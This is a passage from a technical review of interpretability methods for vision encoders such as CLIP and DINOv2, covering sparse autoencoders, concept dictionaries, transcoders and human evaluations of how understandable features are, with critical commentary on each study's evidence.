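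$$\phi_n(x)=\sum_{\ell'>\ell}\sum_h\sum_i\big(p_i\,\alpha_i^{\ell',h}\big)\,\big(P\,W^{\ell',h}w_n\big)$$

The first bracket depends on the image, while the second is a fixed direction for each later head. In a 12-layer ViT-B, these effects were largest for neurons in layers 8 to 10, and each neuron had a significant effect on less than 2 per cent of images. Replacing a neuron's effect with a single direction, scaled differently for each image, caused almost no loss of accuracy.

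The table compares the second-order effect with the ordinary indirect effect. To measure the indirect effect, the researchers averaged the activations of all neurons in layer 9 and let the rest of the network respond.

| Layer 9 | Accuracy after ablation | Variance along one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect effect | 52.3% | 11.0% |
| Second-order effect | 29.6% | 48.2% |

Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the smaller loss under the first ablation to self-repair, in which later layers compensate for the missing neurons. The second ablation avoids this by subtracting the neurons' contributions from the output and leaving everything else unchanged. It measures how much of the normal output passed along these routes, whereas the first ablation gives the accuracy CLIP would actually have without the layer's variation, 52.3 per cent. The formula also leaves out effects that pass through later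 feedforward modules and any influence of a neuron on where later heads attend.

Each neuron's effect lies roughly along one direction in CLIP's shared image-text space, so a few weighted text embeddings can describe it. One neuron's descriptions included falling snow, extreme weather and a holiday service, while another's included stretch limousines, pinstriped suits and yachts. Such polysemantic neurons, which respond to several concepts, are hard to interpret and also make CLIP easier to fool. Researchers generated pictures containing concepts that share neurons with a wrong class, and CLIP often misclassified them.

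### Reading concepts from a head's weights

TextSpan's descriptions depend on the images it receives, and it gives only one list for a whole head. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) presents SITH, a method that uses no images. SITH applies singular value decomposition to a head's matrix $W^{\ell,h}$, as Zhou and colleagues did to a probe's weights. In a ViT-L, this gives 64 pairs of directions $v_m$ and $u_m$ per head. The further a token extends along $v_m$, the more of $u_m$ the head writes into the residual stream. SITH multiplies each $u_m$ by $P$ to map it into the text embedding space, then describes it as a sum of a few concepts from a large vocabulary. It picks the concepts one by one, with a bonus for those that resemble the ones already chosen.

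One direction in layer 23 is described by the concepts "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds", and another in layer 20 by "two girls", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards". Head 11 of layer 21, which TextSpan labels as geographic, has a direction described by "ocean beach", "surf culture" and "southern california". TextSpan and the method that produced these descriptions used different evidence, so their agreement on this head supports both.

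Gentile and colleagues had a language model rate how coherent the concept sets were. Those ratings are weak evidence because the bonus for similar concepts makes a set look coherent whatever the direction encodes. Stronger evidence is that CLIP lost very little accuracy when they replaced the directions in the last layer with their text descriptions.

The decomposition uses only the weights, not images, so it shows what a head can write but not how often real images make it do so. It also forces the 64 written directions $u_m$ to be perpendicular. If a head uses overlapping directions for its concepts, as superposition would suggest, some of the $u_m$ will be mixtures of concepts.

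On Waterbirds, removing the directions related to backgrounds raised the worst-group accuracy from 47.9 to 70.6 per cent, while removing as many random directions lowered it to 45.1. Gentile and colleagues report 68.0 per cent for TextSpan, but they set its heads to zero instead of to their average. Gandelsman and colleagues had reached 72.9 per cent using averages. SITH's finer edits are therefore not clearly better here, although they need no images. The method was much less effective at suppressing unsafe content. For unsafe text queries, the share of searches that found the matching safe image rose only from 29.3 to 29.5 per cent, compared with 46.3 per cent for a model trained for this purpose.

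### Circuits for abstract concepts

A circuit is a set of connected attention heads and neurons that together produce an output. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits behind abstract concepts, which have no fixed appearance, in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*. They hypothesised that an encoder recognises "angry" through concrete things that stand for it, such as fire or a frowning face. They collected 269,610 icons for 1,355 abstract concepts and studied a CLIP ViT-B and a DINOv2 model of the same size.

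To avoid polysemantic neurons, they replaced each feedforward module with a transcoder. This is a wider network that learns to reproduce the module's output from its input, using a limited number of active features:

$$\mathrm{TC}(z)=W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\top}\,\mathrm{top}_k\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}z+b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big)+b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Here $\mathrm{top}_k$ keeps the $k$ largest of 49,152 features and sets the rest to zero. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a representation from itself, whereas a transcoder approximates a computation, so a transcoder is better suited to tracing causes. With $k = 1{,}024$, however, there are more active features than entries in the vector they rebuild (768), so the description is not very sparse.

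The strength of the connection from feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is the activation of $s$ multiplied by the rate at which $t$ changes with that activation. Ding and colleagues assigned a credit of 1 to the score for the abstract concept, then distributed it backwards along the positive connections in proportion to their strength. For example, if two features connect to the score with strengths of 3 and 1, they receive credits of 0.75 and 0.25, and each credit is then split among that feature's own inputs.

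In CLIP, most of the credit went to the early and middle layers. Features for colours and simple shapes dominated throughout, but the share of features for objects, abstract ideas and text grew with depth. Icons with the concept's name written on them produced a separate route, from visual features such as black strokes to features for text. That route was much weaker in DINOv2, which fits the finding by Gjølbye and colleagues that DINOv2 has almost no link between written words and the things they name.

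The evidence that concrete concepts stand for abstract ones is less secure. Human annotators found a specific relation to the abstract concept in 74.6 per cent of high-credit links, compared with 22.9 per cent of links that paired features with the wrong concept. But the labels for features in the "angry" circuit came from a vocabulary of things visible in icons for "angry", so they would fit "angry" better than another concept even if the credits were meaningless. Low-credit features from the same circuit would have been a fairer comparison.

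Ding and colleagues also added random noise to the features on the highest-credit paths. Strong noise on features that held half of the credit reduced the probability of the correct concept to about a seventh, while noise on random features had almost no effect. This confirms that the paths matter for the output, as expected, since the researchers had selected them for their influence on it. It doesn't show that the paths represent the concept "fire". A more direct test would be to switch off only the fire features and check whether "angry" becomes less likely while unrelated concepts stay as likely as before.

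## Sparse dictionaries of concepts

Instead of examining neurons one by one, researchers can use a sparse dictionary, which describes a representation $z$ as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long list:

$$z\approx\sum_{i=1}^{c}w_i\,d_i,\qquad w_i\ge 0,\quad\text{most } w_i=0$$

Each $d_i$ is a dictionary entry, and $w_i$ is its strength in this image. The dictionary usually has many more entries than the vector has dimensions, so many different sums would fit equally well. Limiting the number of active entries narrows the choice. Researchers can take the entries from a vocabulary, so that each one has a name, or learn them from the encoder's vectors and work out afterwards what they mean.

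### A fixed dictionary of words

CLIP's text encoder is a convenient source of named directions, because it turns any word into a vector that CLIP can compare with images. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling et al., 2024) builds a dictionary from the 10,000 most common words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in a large collection of web captions. SpLiCE describes each image with a few of these entries.

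They first had to correct for what researchers call the modality gap. Any two CLIP image vectors tend to be similar, and so do any two text vectors, but the similarity between an image and a text is usually close to zero. The two kinds of vector occupy separate regions, and adding up word vectors with positive weights only gives another vector in the text region. SpLiCE therefore subtracts the average image vector from every image and the average word vector from every word, and rescales the results to length 1. It then solves

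$$\min_{w\ge 0}\;\|Cw-z\|^2+2\lambda\sum_i w_i$$

The columns of $C$ are the centred word vectors, and $z$ is the centred image vector. The left-hand term measures how badly the weighted words fit the image. The other term penalises the sum of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero. Ideally it would count the words in use, but searching through all combinations of 15,000 entries is impractical. Bhalla and colleagues chose $\lambda$ so that each image received 5 to 20 words. They ruled out negative weights because "minus tiger" has no clear meaning. Allowing negative weights improved the fit slightly, but the chosen words matched human captions less well.

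The descriptions can reveal quirks of a dataset. SpLiCE's description of ImageNet's monarch butterflies included "lilac flowers", and nearly half of the monarch photographs in the validation set contained purple flowers.

The rebuilt vectors kept much of CLIP's zero-shot accuracy, but they were often no more similar to the original vectors than vectors built from a random dictionary of the same size. Bhalla and colleagues believe that SpLiCE captures the meaning of an image and leaves out non-semantic information. Their results suggest that some of the missing information was meaningful, because accuracy on ImageNet rose considerably when they added class names such as "red-breasted merganser" to the dictionary. If a concept has no common short name, SpLiCE has to describe it with related words or leave it out. SpLiCE also produces an unordered list, which cannot show which object is red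 unless the dictionary contains an entry such as "red cube".

SpLiCE also lets researchers edit an image's concept weights. Bhalla and colleagues set the weights of "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero for photographs of celebrities. Zero-shot accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 88 to 69 per cent, while accuracy for gender fell only from 97 to 96. The edit evidently removed much of the information about glasses from the rebuilt vectors, but it doesn't show that CLIP's original vectors store this information only along those two directions.

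### One decomposition for all images

SpLiCE solves a separate problem for each image, so it may describe similar images with different words. Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, propose a generalisation called GRACE, which learns one mapping for all images:

$$w=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\alpha\odot H(z)}{\tau}\right),\qquad \tilde z=w^{\top}CQ$$

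Here the rows of $C$ are word vectors, and $\alpha$ contains the cosine similarity between the image and each word. A small network $H$ multiplies each similarity by a relevance between 0 and 1, which helps prevent many synonyms from becoming active together, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the softmax concentrates weight on the top words. The learned matrix $Q$ moves the word vectors towards the region occupied by image vectors without changing the angles between the word vectors.

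GRACE is trained so that each rebuilt image vector is closest to its own original, without having to match it exactly, and so that any two images are as similar after rebuilding as before. Other terms in the training loss favour short descriptions and similar descriptions within a category.

CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 61.9 per cent. It fell to 42.9 per cent with SpLiCE's rebuilt vectors and to 48.0 per cent with GRACE's. EXPLAIN-R, which gets its concepts from a separate captioning model, reached 50.8 per cent, although Peirone and colleagues state that GRACE consistently outperforms it at classification. GRACE preserved CLIP's original predictions best, scoring 60.2, compared with 51.3 for SpLiCE and 50.2 for EXPLAIN-R.

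The vocabulary still limits GRACE. With words from ImageNet captions, its accuracy on a dataset of flower species was 32.1 per cent, about half of CLIP's 63.4. Its main words for oscilloscopes included "ultrasound", "heartbeat" and "casio g". These are sensible choices from the list, but a reader who saw only these words would probably not guess the object.

### Learning the dictionary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its entries from the encoder's vectors, so it doesn't need a vocabulary or a text encoder and also works on DINO. For a representation $v$, it computes

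$$a=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\top}(v-b)\big),\qquad \hat v=W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\top}a+b$$

The encoder matrix gives every dictionary entry a score. TopK keeps only the $K$ largest, and the decoder adds up the corresponding entries, which are the rows of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$. The offset $b$ is also learned. Training minimises

$$L=\|v-\hat v\|^2+\lambda\sum_i|a_i|$$

With TopK, $\lambda$ is zero because the rule itself limits the number of active entries. Earlier SAEs kept every positive score and relied on the penalty to make most entries zero.

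For example, suppose the encoder and decoder both use the ship, car and lemon directions from the illustration of superposition, $(0.87, 0.5)$, $(-0.87, 0.5)$ and $(0,-1)$, with $b=0$ and $K=1$.

| Image | $v$ | Ship, car and lemon scores | Rebuilt vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship with strength 2 | (1.74, 1.0) | 2.0, −1.0, −1.0 | (1.74, 1.0) |
| Ship with strength 2, car with strength 1 | (0.87, 1.5) | 1.5, 0.0, −1.5 | (1.31, 0.75) |

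The SAE describes the ship correctly when it appears alone. When a car is also present, the SAE underestimates the ship and misses the car. Raising $K$ to 2 wouldn't help, because the car's score is zero. SpLiCE's optimization, given the same three directions and a small penalty, would find strengths close to 2 for the ship and 1 for the car. An SAE is much faster because it computes all its scores in one step, but that step can fail when directions overlap. Retraining the SAE's encoder can't fix every case here. The three directions add up to zero, so a linear ship score that ignored cars and lemons would also have to be zero for ships.

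Increasing $K$, the number of features active per image, makes an SAE's description of the image more complete but less simple. Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained SAEs on a CLIP ViT-L. With one active feature per image, the SAE explained 31.3 per cent of the variance in the representation. With 20 it explained 66.8 per cent, and with 50 it explained 74.9 per cent. Even with 50 features, a quarter of the variance is unexplained, and that quarter could include information about a small object or an unusual colour. These figures also don't measure whether people can understand the features or whether a second training run would find the same ones.

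### CLS tokens, patch tokens and nested dictionaries

An SAE trained on CLS tokens receives one vector per image, so its features describe whole images, such as "a photograph of a koala". An SAE trained on patch tokens receives hundreds of vectors per image and can learn features for parts, textures and edges. Researchers can then change a feature in one region and leave the rest of the image alone. Pach and colleagues used CLS tokens to study what the features respond to. For their experiments with a language model, which receives the patch tokens, they trained the SAE on two randomly chosen tokens per image.

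A feature active on a patch may not describe that patch, because attention can bring in information from elsewhere in the image. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained the layer that connects a vision encoder to a language model so that an SAE made for the language model's text could also reconstruct the visual tokens. The SAE's features already had text labels, so they could check whether the token that most strongly activated a feature labelled "cat", for example, lay inside the box around the cat. With a small Gemma language model, the strongest token was inside the correct box in 93 per cent of cases for DINOv2 and 20 per cent for CLIP. CLIP did better with larger language models, so the encoder only partly explains its low score, but DINOv2 stayed well ahead.

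Hierarchical dictionaries address a different problem, which is how broad each feature should be. A flat SAE has no reason to prefer one entry for birds over several entries for parrots, gulls and owls. A Matryoshka SAE, which takes its name from Russian nesting dolls, has to rebuild the representation several times, each time with a larger part of its dictionary:

$$L_{\mathrm{nested}}=\sum_{m\in\mathcal M}\|v-\hat v^{(1:m)}\|$$

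Here $\hat v^{(1:m)}$ uses only the first $m$ entries. Pach and colleagues used four values of $m$, from 6.25 per cent of the dictionary to all of it. The first group has to give a rough description by itself, which favours broad concepts, and later groups can add detail. The loss encourages this order but doesn't link "parrot" to "bird", for example, so it doesn't guarantee a true hierarchy. At the same dictionary size, the nested version explained about 2 or 3 percentage points less variance than the flat one, but its best features responded to more uniform sets of images.

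### A dictionary for DINOv2

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 32,000 entries on the last layer of a DINOv2 ViT-Base, whose tokens have 768 dimensions. The SAE used about eight active features per token and explained more than 88 per cent of the variance. To make the dictionary more reproducible, they required every entry to be a weighted average of typical token vectors.

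They then asked which features a linear probe relies on. If a probe multiplies a token by a matrix $W$, its output is approximately a sum over features, and the average size of each term gives the feature's importance:

$$Wv\approx\sum_i a_i\,(Wd_i),\qquad \text{importance}_i=\overline{a_i}\,(Wd_i)$$

This works because the probe is linear, and it covers only the part of the representation that the dictionary rebuilds. It also favours features that are active on many tokens. A feature with the same activation in every image would score highly even though it couldn't help tell images apart.

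Classification drew on the widest range of features, probably because a probe for 1,000 classes has far more outputs than one for depth. Its most important features included object parts and what Fel and colleagues call "Elsewhere" concepts. In images of rabbits, one such feature was active almost everywhere except on the rabbit. When the researchers masked the rabbit, the feature stopped being active, so it was not simply detecting grass or another typical background.

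Fel and colleagues interpret these features as a learned negation, roughly "a rabbit is present, but not here". A simpler explanation is that attention may spread the information that there is a rabbit to every token. The "Elsewhere" pattern would then come partly from the SAE's limit on active features, because on the rabbit's own patches more specific features, such as ears and fur, would fill that limit. In either case, a heatmap of the rabbit feature would wrongly suggest that the probe recognises rabbits from their background.

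Segmentation relied on boundary features. The 50 most important features were all active along the outlines of objects, and their directions were unusually similar.

To study depth estimation, Fel and colleagues removed particular cues from photographs and recorded how the 100 most important features changed. One cluster responded to perspective, such as converging lines, another to shadows and gradual changes in light, and a third to sudden changes in fine detail, such as the transition from a sharp object to a blurred background. Some features responded to a mixture of cues. These responses plausibly explain how a linear probe can estimate depth from DINOv2, although the alterations may have affected more than one cue.

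Hundreds of features were active only on the register tokens, while only one was active exclusively on the CLS token. The register features responded to properties of the whole photograph, including lighting, motion blur and lens distortion. This fits the earlier evidence that a decoder can recover a scene's general appearance from the registers alone.

### Directions or regions

SAEs are based on a version of the linear representation hypothesis in which an encoder has many more concepts than dimensions, the concepts' directions are nearly perpendicular, and only a few concepts are active at a time. In the DINOv2 dictionary, however, the entries were more similar to one another than random directions would be and were concentrated in part of the space. Some pairs, such as the entries for white and black shirts, pointed in almost opposite directions. Three features were active throughout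 the dataset and encoded whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom.

Some of these departures may come from the method. SAE activations here can't be negative, so a property that varies in both directions along a line needs two opposite entries. The entries also had to be averages of typical tokens, and token vectors vary much more in some directions than in others. Fel and colleagues mention this uneven variation as a possible explanation for the concentration. The dictionary's shape is therefore weak evidence about how the representation is shaped.

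The researchers also examined the tokens without a dictionary. Within one photograph, the patch tokens lay close to a smooth, low-dimensional surface. Position alone did not explain this, because the surface remained smooth after they removed the directions that encode position.

These observations led them to propose the Minkowski representation hypothesis. It says that the encoder has groups of reference points, called archetypes, and that each token is a sum of mixtures from a few groups:

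$$x=\sum_{g\in S}\sum_j z_{g,j}\,a_{g,j},\qquad z_{g,j}\ge 0,\quad \sum_j z_{g,j}=1$$

$S$ is the small set of groups that the token uses, and $a_{g,j}$ is archetype $j$ of group $g$. For example, a token might combine 0.8 rabbit and 0.2 fox from a group for animals with 0.9 brown and 0.1 white from a group for colours. The weights in each group add up to 1, so "rabbit" can't grow without limit. A concept is a point or a region that a token can approach, whereas the linear hypothesis treats it as a direction along which a token can move indefinitely. (For a fixed choice of groups, the points that this formula allows form a Minkowski sum.)

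The theoretical argument for the hypothesis is based on how attention works. An attention head's weights are positive and add up to 1, so its output is a weighted average of vectors, and the attention module adds up the outputs of its heads. This matches the formula exactly for a single image. However, the vectors are computed from each image's tokens, while the hypothesis needs archetypes such as "rabbit" that stay fixed across images. The argument also leaves out the feedforward modules.

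Fel and colleagues describe their experimental evidence as preliminary. They found that a straight line between two tokens quickly moves away from real tokens, while a path through neighbouring tokens stays close to them. The path stays close almost by construction, and the straight-line result counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, because a Minkowski sum of such regions contains the straight line between any two of its points. The result is consistent with the hypothesis if different tokens use different groups, or if real tokens fill only part of the region.

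They also found that mixtures of just ten archetypes per image could rebuild that image's tokens at least as accurately as the SAE. But the archetypes were chosen separately for each image, while the SAE had to use one dictionary for all images. The archetypes formed clusters that tended to be active together, as the hypothesis predicts, though other arrangements could also produce clusters.

If the hypothesis is right, the groups may be impossible to identify from one layer. For example, adding a number from 0 to 1 to a number from 0 to 2 can give any number from 0 to 3, but so can adding two numbers from 0 to 1.5. We can't tell from the range of sums alone which pair of ranges produced it. Fel and colleagues suggest that attention weights and earlier layers could provide the missing information.

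### Changing an answer by changing a feature

With a dictionary, researchers can change one feature and see whether the system that receives the representation responds. Pach and colleagues did this with LLaVA, a vision-language model that uses CLIP. They inserted an SAE after CLIP's layer 22, set one feature to a chosen value in every token, and passed the rebuilt tokens to the unchanged language model.

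In one example, LLaVA received a blank white image and a request for a short love poem. As the researchers increased a feature associated with pencils, the poem first took on attributes of pencils and eventually was only about them. In another example, they lowered a knife feature below zero for a photograph of knives and strawberries on a cutting board. LLaVA first called the knives wooden utensils and then stopped mentioning them, but still described the strawberries and the board.

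They also tested many features by asking for a one-word description of the image. The score was the CLIP similarity between the answer and the 16 images that most strongly activated the altered feature. On the white image, altering the feature raised the average score from 0.212 to 0.259. Random pairs of images and class names scored 0.185 and correct pairs 0.283, so the increase was about half the difference between a random and a correct match. The result was similar on ImageNet photographs.

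These experiments show that the language model responds to the features' directions, but they are weaker evidence that it uses the same features on ordinary images. The one-word test set the feature to 100 in every token, which may be far outside its normal range. A negative value not only removes a feature but also pushes the tokens in the opposite direction. Setting the feature to zero on images where it is normally active would better test whether the model uses it.

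Many features may have no precise effect. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) developed measures of how precisely changing a feature affects CLIP's output, and found that 10 to 15 per cent of both neurons and SAE features could be steered. SAEs still provided thousands more steerable features, which seems to be due to the size of their dictionaries, since the proportion was similar for neurons. Suppressing selected features also improved results on Waterbirds and protected CLIP against misleading written labels, with the best results in the middle layers.

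For some uses, the exact design of the SAE matters little. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) used SAE features to adjust CLIP's vectors for classification, and accuracy changed by less than one point across a fourfold range of dictionary sizes and an eightfold range of $K$.

Kravets and colleagues made more local edits by adding or subtracting a text feature's direction only at the tokens that cover an object. They report improvements of 35 per cent in removing objects and 47 per cent in replacing them over the best methods that edit the vision encoder. Their system was built for editing, with a connecting layer trained to make the tokens compatible with text features, so the results do not show how an ordinary vision-language model encodes objects.

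### Sparse training and cross-layer transcoders

An SAE describes an encoder after training and always loses some information. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) instead trained CLIP to produce sparse vectors from the start. They widened the final image and text vectors to 55,296 entries and set negative entries to zero, but kept CLIP's usual matching loss. In small trials, removing negative values without widening the vectors lowered accuracy. Adding a TopK rule or a sparsity penalty also worked less well, perhaps because it made the vectors sparse too early in training. In the large model, only 0.66 per cent of the entries were active.

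Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, kept an existing CLIP and replaced its feedforward modules. They used cross-layer transcoders, which differ from ordinary transcoders, such as those of Ding and colleagues, in also using the sparse features of all earlier layers:

$$\hat y_j=\sum_{i\le j}z_i\,W^{i\to j}$$

Here $z_i$ holds the sparse features of layer $i$, and $\hat y_j$ approximates the output of the feedforward module in layer $j$. Each term in the sum is the contribution of one earlier layer.

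The table shows zero-shot accuracy before and after each change. The SAE, which Qin and colleagues used for comparison, is a published one from the Prisma toolkit.

| Method | Encoder and test | Original | Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | CLIP ViT-B/32, average of six datasets | 57.5% | 56.6% |
| Sparse CLIP | CLIP ViT-L/14, average of six datasets | 75.1% | 75.6% |
| Sparse CLIP | CLIP ViT-L/14, ImageNet | 78.0% | 77.1% |
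| Cross-layer transcoder, all layers, CLS token only | CLIP ViT-B/32, ImageNet-100 | 80.4% | 80.9% |
| Cross-layer transcoder, last five layers, all tokens | CLIP ViT-B/32, ImageNet-100 | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| Cross-layer transcoder, all layers, all tokens | CLIP ViT-B/32, ImageNet-100 | 80.4% | 68.9% |

Sparse CLIP kept its average accuracy, which is good evidence that sparse representations need not be worse for classification. But the share of COCO images for which it ranked a correct caption first fell from 62.7 to 59.9 per cent. Qin and colleagues suspect that the sparse vectors mostly encode an image's main subject, while COCO captions often mention several subjects.

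One measure of interpretability is the average similarity between the images that activate each feature. On ImageNet, the score was 0.549 for Sparse CLIP and 0.519 for the Prisma SAE, compared with 0.485 for the dataset as a whole. Sparse CLIP scored higher, as expected, but the comparison isn't fair because the SAE belongs to a smaller encoder and had about twice as many active features per image. Pach and colleagues found that stricter limits on the number of active features generally produce more uniform features. Sparse CLIP also can't explain an existing encoder, because it is a new model that must be trained on billions of image-text pairs.

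Cross-layer transcoders describe an existing encoder, but their best accuracy scores are less impressive than they look. Gandelsman and colleagues had found that the direct contributions of CLIP's feedforward modules to the CLS token hardly matter for classification, at least in a larger CLIP model, so even a rough approximation might preserve accuracy. In a harder test, where the transcoders replaced the modules for all tokens in all layers, accuracy fell by more than 11 points as errors built up from layer to layer. Ordinary transcoders did slightly better, at 70.1 per cent.

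The cross-layer version adds a score for each layer's contribution. Each module's output depended mostly on features from its own layer in the patch tokens, but on features from many layers in the CLS token. Chatzoudis and colleagues tested the scores on the last module. On ImageNet-100, removing the highest-scoring layer's contribution lowered accuracy from 80.5 to 74.9 per cent, while keeping only the top four of the twelve layers left accuracy unchanged. On COCO, removing the top layer's contribution lowered performance by only 0.3 points. The scores may also depend on how training happened to divide credit among the layers, because the residual stream carries much of the same information through several of them. The scores identify layers that matter for the rebuilt output, but finding out which concepts those layers contribute still requires interpreting the individual features.

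## Whether the concepts found are understandable and stable

To interpret a feature, researchers usually look at the images that activate it most and give it a name. They can check the result in four separate ways, by testing whether people can predict where in a new image the feature will be active, whether people can say what it stands for, whether it matches an independently labelled concept, and whether training the dictionary a second time finds it again. Features often pass one of these tests and fail another.

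### Choosing between two images

Early tests asked for an easier judgment than any of these. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed people nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. People then picked which of two new images activated the unit more, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The experiment covered 767 units from nine networks and produced more than 130,000 responses. With photographs as examples, people chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time for every network. Larger models and larger training sets made no practical difference, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. Scores dropped sharply when the two new images had less extreme activations.

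*Capability ≠ Interpretability* identifies a flaw in this design. If the nine least activating images all show corn, and one of the new images shows corn, people can pick the other one without knowing what the unit responds to. When the researchers replaced the most activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit, people still chose correctly in 60.0 per cent of trials for a ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a ViT-B/32.

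In the original experiment, the ResNet scored 83 per cent and the ViT 80 per cent. Subtracting the new baselines reverses their order, leaving 23 points for the ResNet and 26.4 for the ViT. But the ResNet could have gained at most 40 points over its baseline and the ViT 46.4, so each made about 57 per cent of its possible gain, and a tie seems as reasonable a conclusion as a reversal. The flaw makes small differences between networks meaningless, but people evidently did learn something from the examples, since both scores are well above the baselines.

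### Synthetic images of what a unit prefers

Researchers also create synthetic images, called feature visualizations, by repeatedly adjusting an image's pixels to raise a unit's activation. Goh and colleagues used them to describe CLIP's neurons. In the comparison by Zimmermann and colleagues, photographs helped people more than synthetic images did for every network tested. Synthetic images were more helpful for a ResNet trained to resist misleading pixel changes than for an ordinary one, but photographs were still far better.

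Synthetic images can also be misleading. According to Zimmermann and colleagues, *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) demonstrated that feature visualizations are not guaranteed to be reliable. Suppose a unit detects dogs perfectly in photographs, with an activation of 5, but reaches 50 for a pattern of coloured noise that no photograph contains. Optimization would find the noise instead of a dog. Conversely, even if a synthetic image looks like a dog, boats might activate the unit too. A visualization is therefore best treated as a guess to check against photographs.

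In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues noted that vision transformers had no generally accepted visualization method. The main experiment in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* used a newer method, MACO, on six vision transformers. Participants saw MACO's synthetic images together with photographs and heatmaps, so we can't tell from the results whether the synthetic images helped.

### Pointing at a feature and naming it

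That experiment tested SAE features instead of neurons and no longer asked participants to choose between two images. It collected 13,400 responses from 377 participants who passed quality checks. In the first task, participants studied examples of a feature and then clicked where they expected it to be active in a new photograph. The researchers compared each click with a heatmap from RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image and records how the feature responds.

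Let $p$ be the share of pixels with less heat than the one clicked, and $p_\mu$ the share with less heat than the average. The localizability score is

$$s=\begin{cases}\dfrac{p}{2p_\mu} & \text{if } p<p_\mu\\[2mm] \dfrac12+\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{2(1-p_\mu)} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A click on a pixel of average heat scores 0.5, and a click on the hottest pixel scores 1. The researchers call 0.5 the chance level, but the expected score of a random click is $0.75-p_\mu/2$, where $p_\mu$ is the share of pixels below the average. This equals 0.5 if half the pixels are below the average. If the heat is concentrated in a small region, so that 80 per cent of pixels are below the average, a random click scores 0.35 on average.

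In the second task, people described the feature in a few words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Plausibility is the similarity, as measured by a CLIP model, between the description and image crops around the points where the feature was most active. Mismatched descriptions and crops score 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. The table gives median localizability out of 100, with a second column for scores based on heatmaps from another method, HSIC.

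| Encoder | Localizability (RISE) | Localizability (HSIC) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-B | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| Supervised ViT-S | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

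The supervised ViT-B beat all four general-purpose encoders of its size at both pointing and naming. When six other image-text models were used as judges instead of CLIP, it still came first at naming among the encoders of its size, and SigLIP still came last.

The pointing result is less uniform. With RISE, DINOv3 trailed the supervised ViT-B by 6.4 points. With HSIC, the gap was only 1.4 points, and both DINOv3 and CLIP overtook the smaller supervised model. DINOv2 and SigLIP were well behind with either method. There is therefore good evidence that people find features harder to locate in DINOv2 and SigLIP, but weak evidence of this for CLIP and DINOv3.

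People were most confident about DINOv2's features, although it came last in localizability and agreement. This is a reason to be cautious about any catalogue that names DINOv2 concepts from their top images, since people can be confident in a wrong name.

### Capability, locality and the choice of ImageNet

The researchers conclude that interpretability is unrelated to an encoder's performance. They found no significant correlation with ImageNet classification, segmentation or the ability to group patches of one object. But they tested only six models, so this is weak evidence of no relationship. The correlation between localizability and classification accuracy was −0.48, which is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from roughly −0.9 to 0.5. For segmentation, the correlations with the three measures of interpretability ranged from −0.54 to −0.77. A real trade-off between capability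 and interpretability could easily produce these correlations. Only the correlations with grouping were close to zero.

A better predictor was locality, which measures how far a feature's activity is confined to a small part of the image. For a heatmap $x$ with $n$ pixels,

$$H(x)=\frac{\sqrt n-\|x\|_1/\|x\|_2}{\sqrt n-1}$$

where $\|x\|_1$ is the sum of the values and $\|x\|_2$ the square root of the sum of their squares. $H$ is 0 if the heat is uniform and 1 if it is all on one pixel. Locality had a correlation of 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement.

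The scoring is unlikely to have created the correlation between locality and localizability, even though both are calculated from RISE heatmaps, because random clicks score lower on concentrated heatmaps. The correlation between locality and naming is also hard to explain that way. It makes sense that a feature active only on a turtle's eye is easier to name than one active over half the scene, but six models are too few to separate the effect of locality from other differences between them. Interpretability also rose with agreement between the encoder and people on coarse similarity, though this was significant only on THINGS, one of the two datasets used to measure that agreement.

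DINOv3 combines strong performance with fairly local features. The researchers attribute this to its training objective, and suggest that similar objectives could make other encoders easier to interpret. Testing this properly would require training two otherwise identical encoders, one with such an objective and one without.

A more serious problem is that the whole procedure depends on ImageNet. The SAEs learned their features from ImageNet photographs. The researchers then took one image from each of 559 broad classes and tested the three features that contributed most to a linear classifier's prediction of its ImageNet label. Supervised training on such labels rewards exactly these features. DINOv2 or SigLIP may have easily understood features for depth, layout or written text, but these would rarely be among the top three for recognising an object such as a mud turtle.

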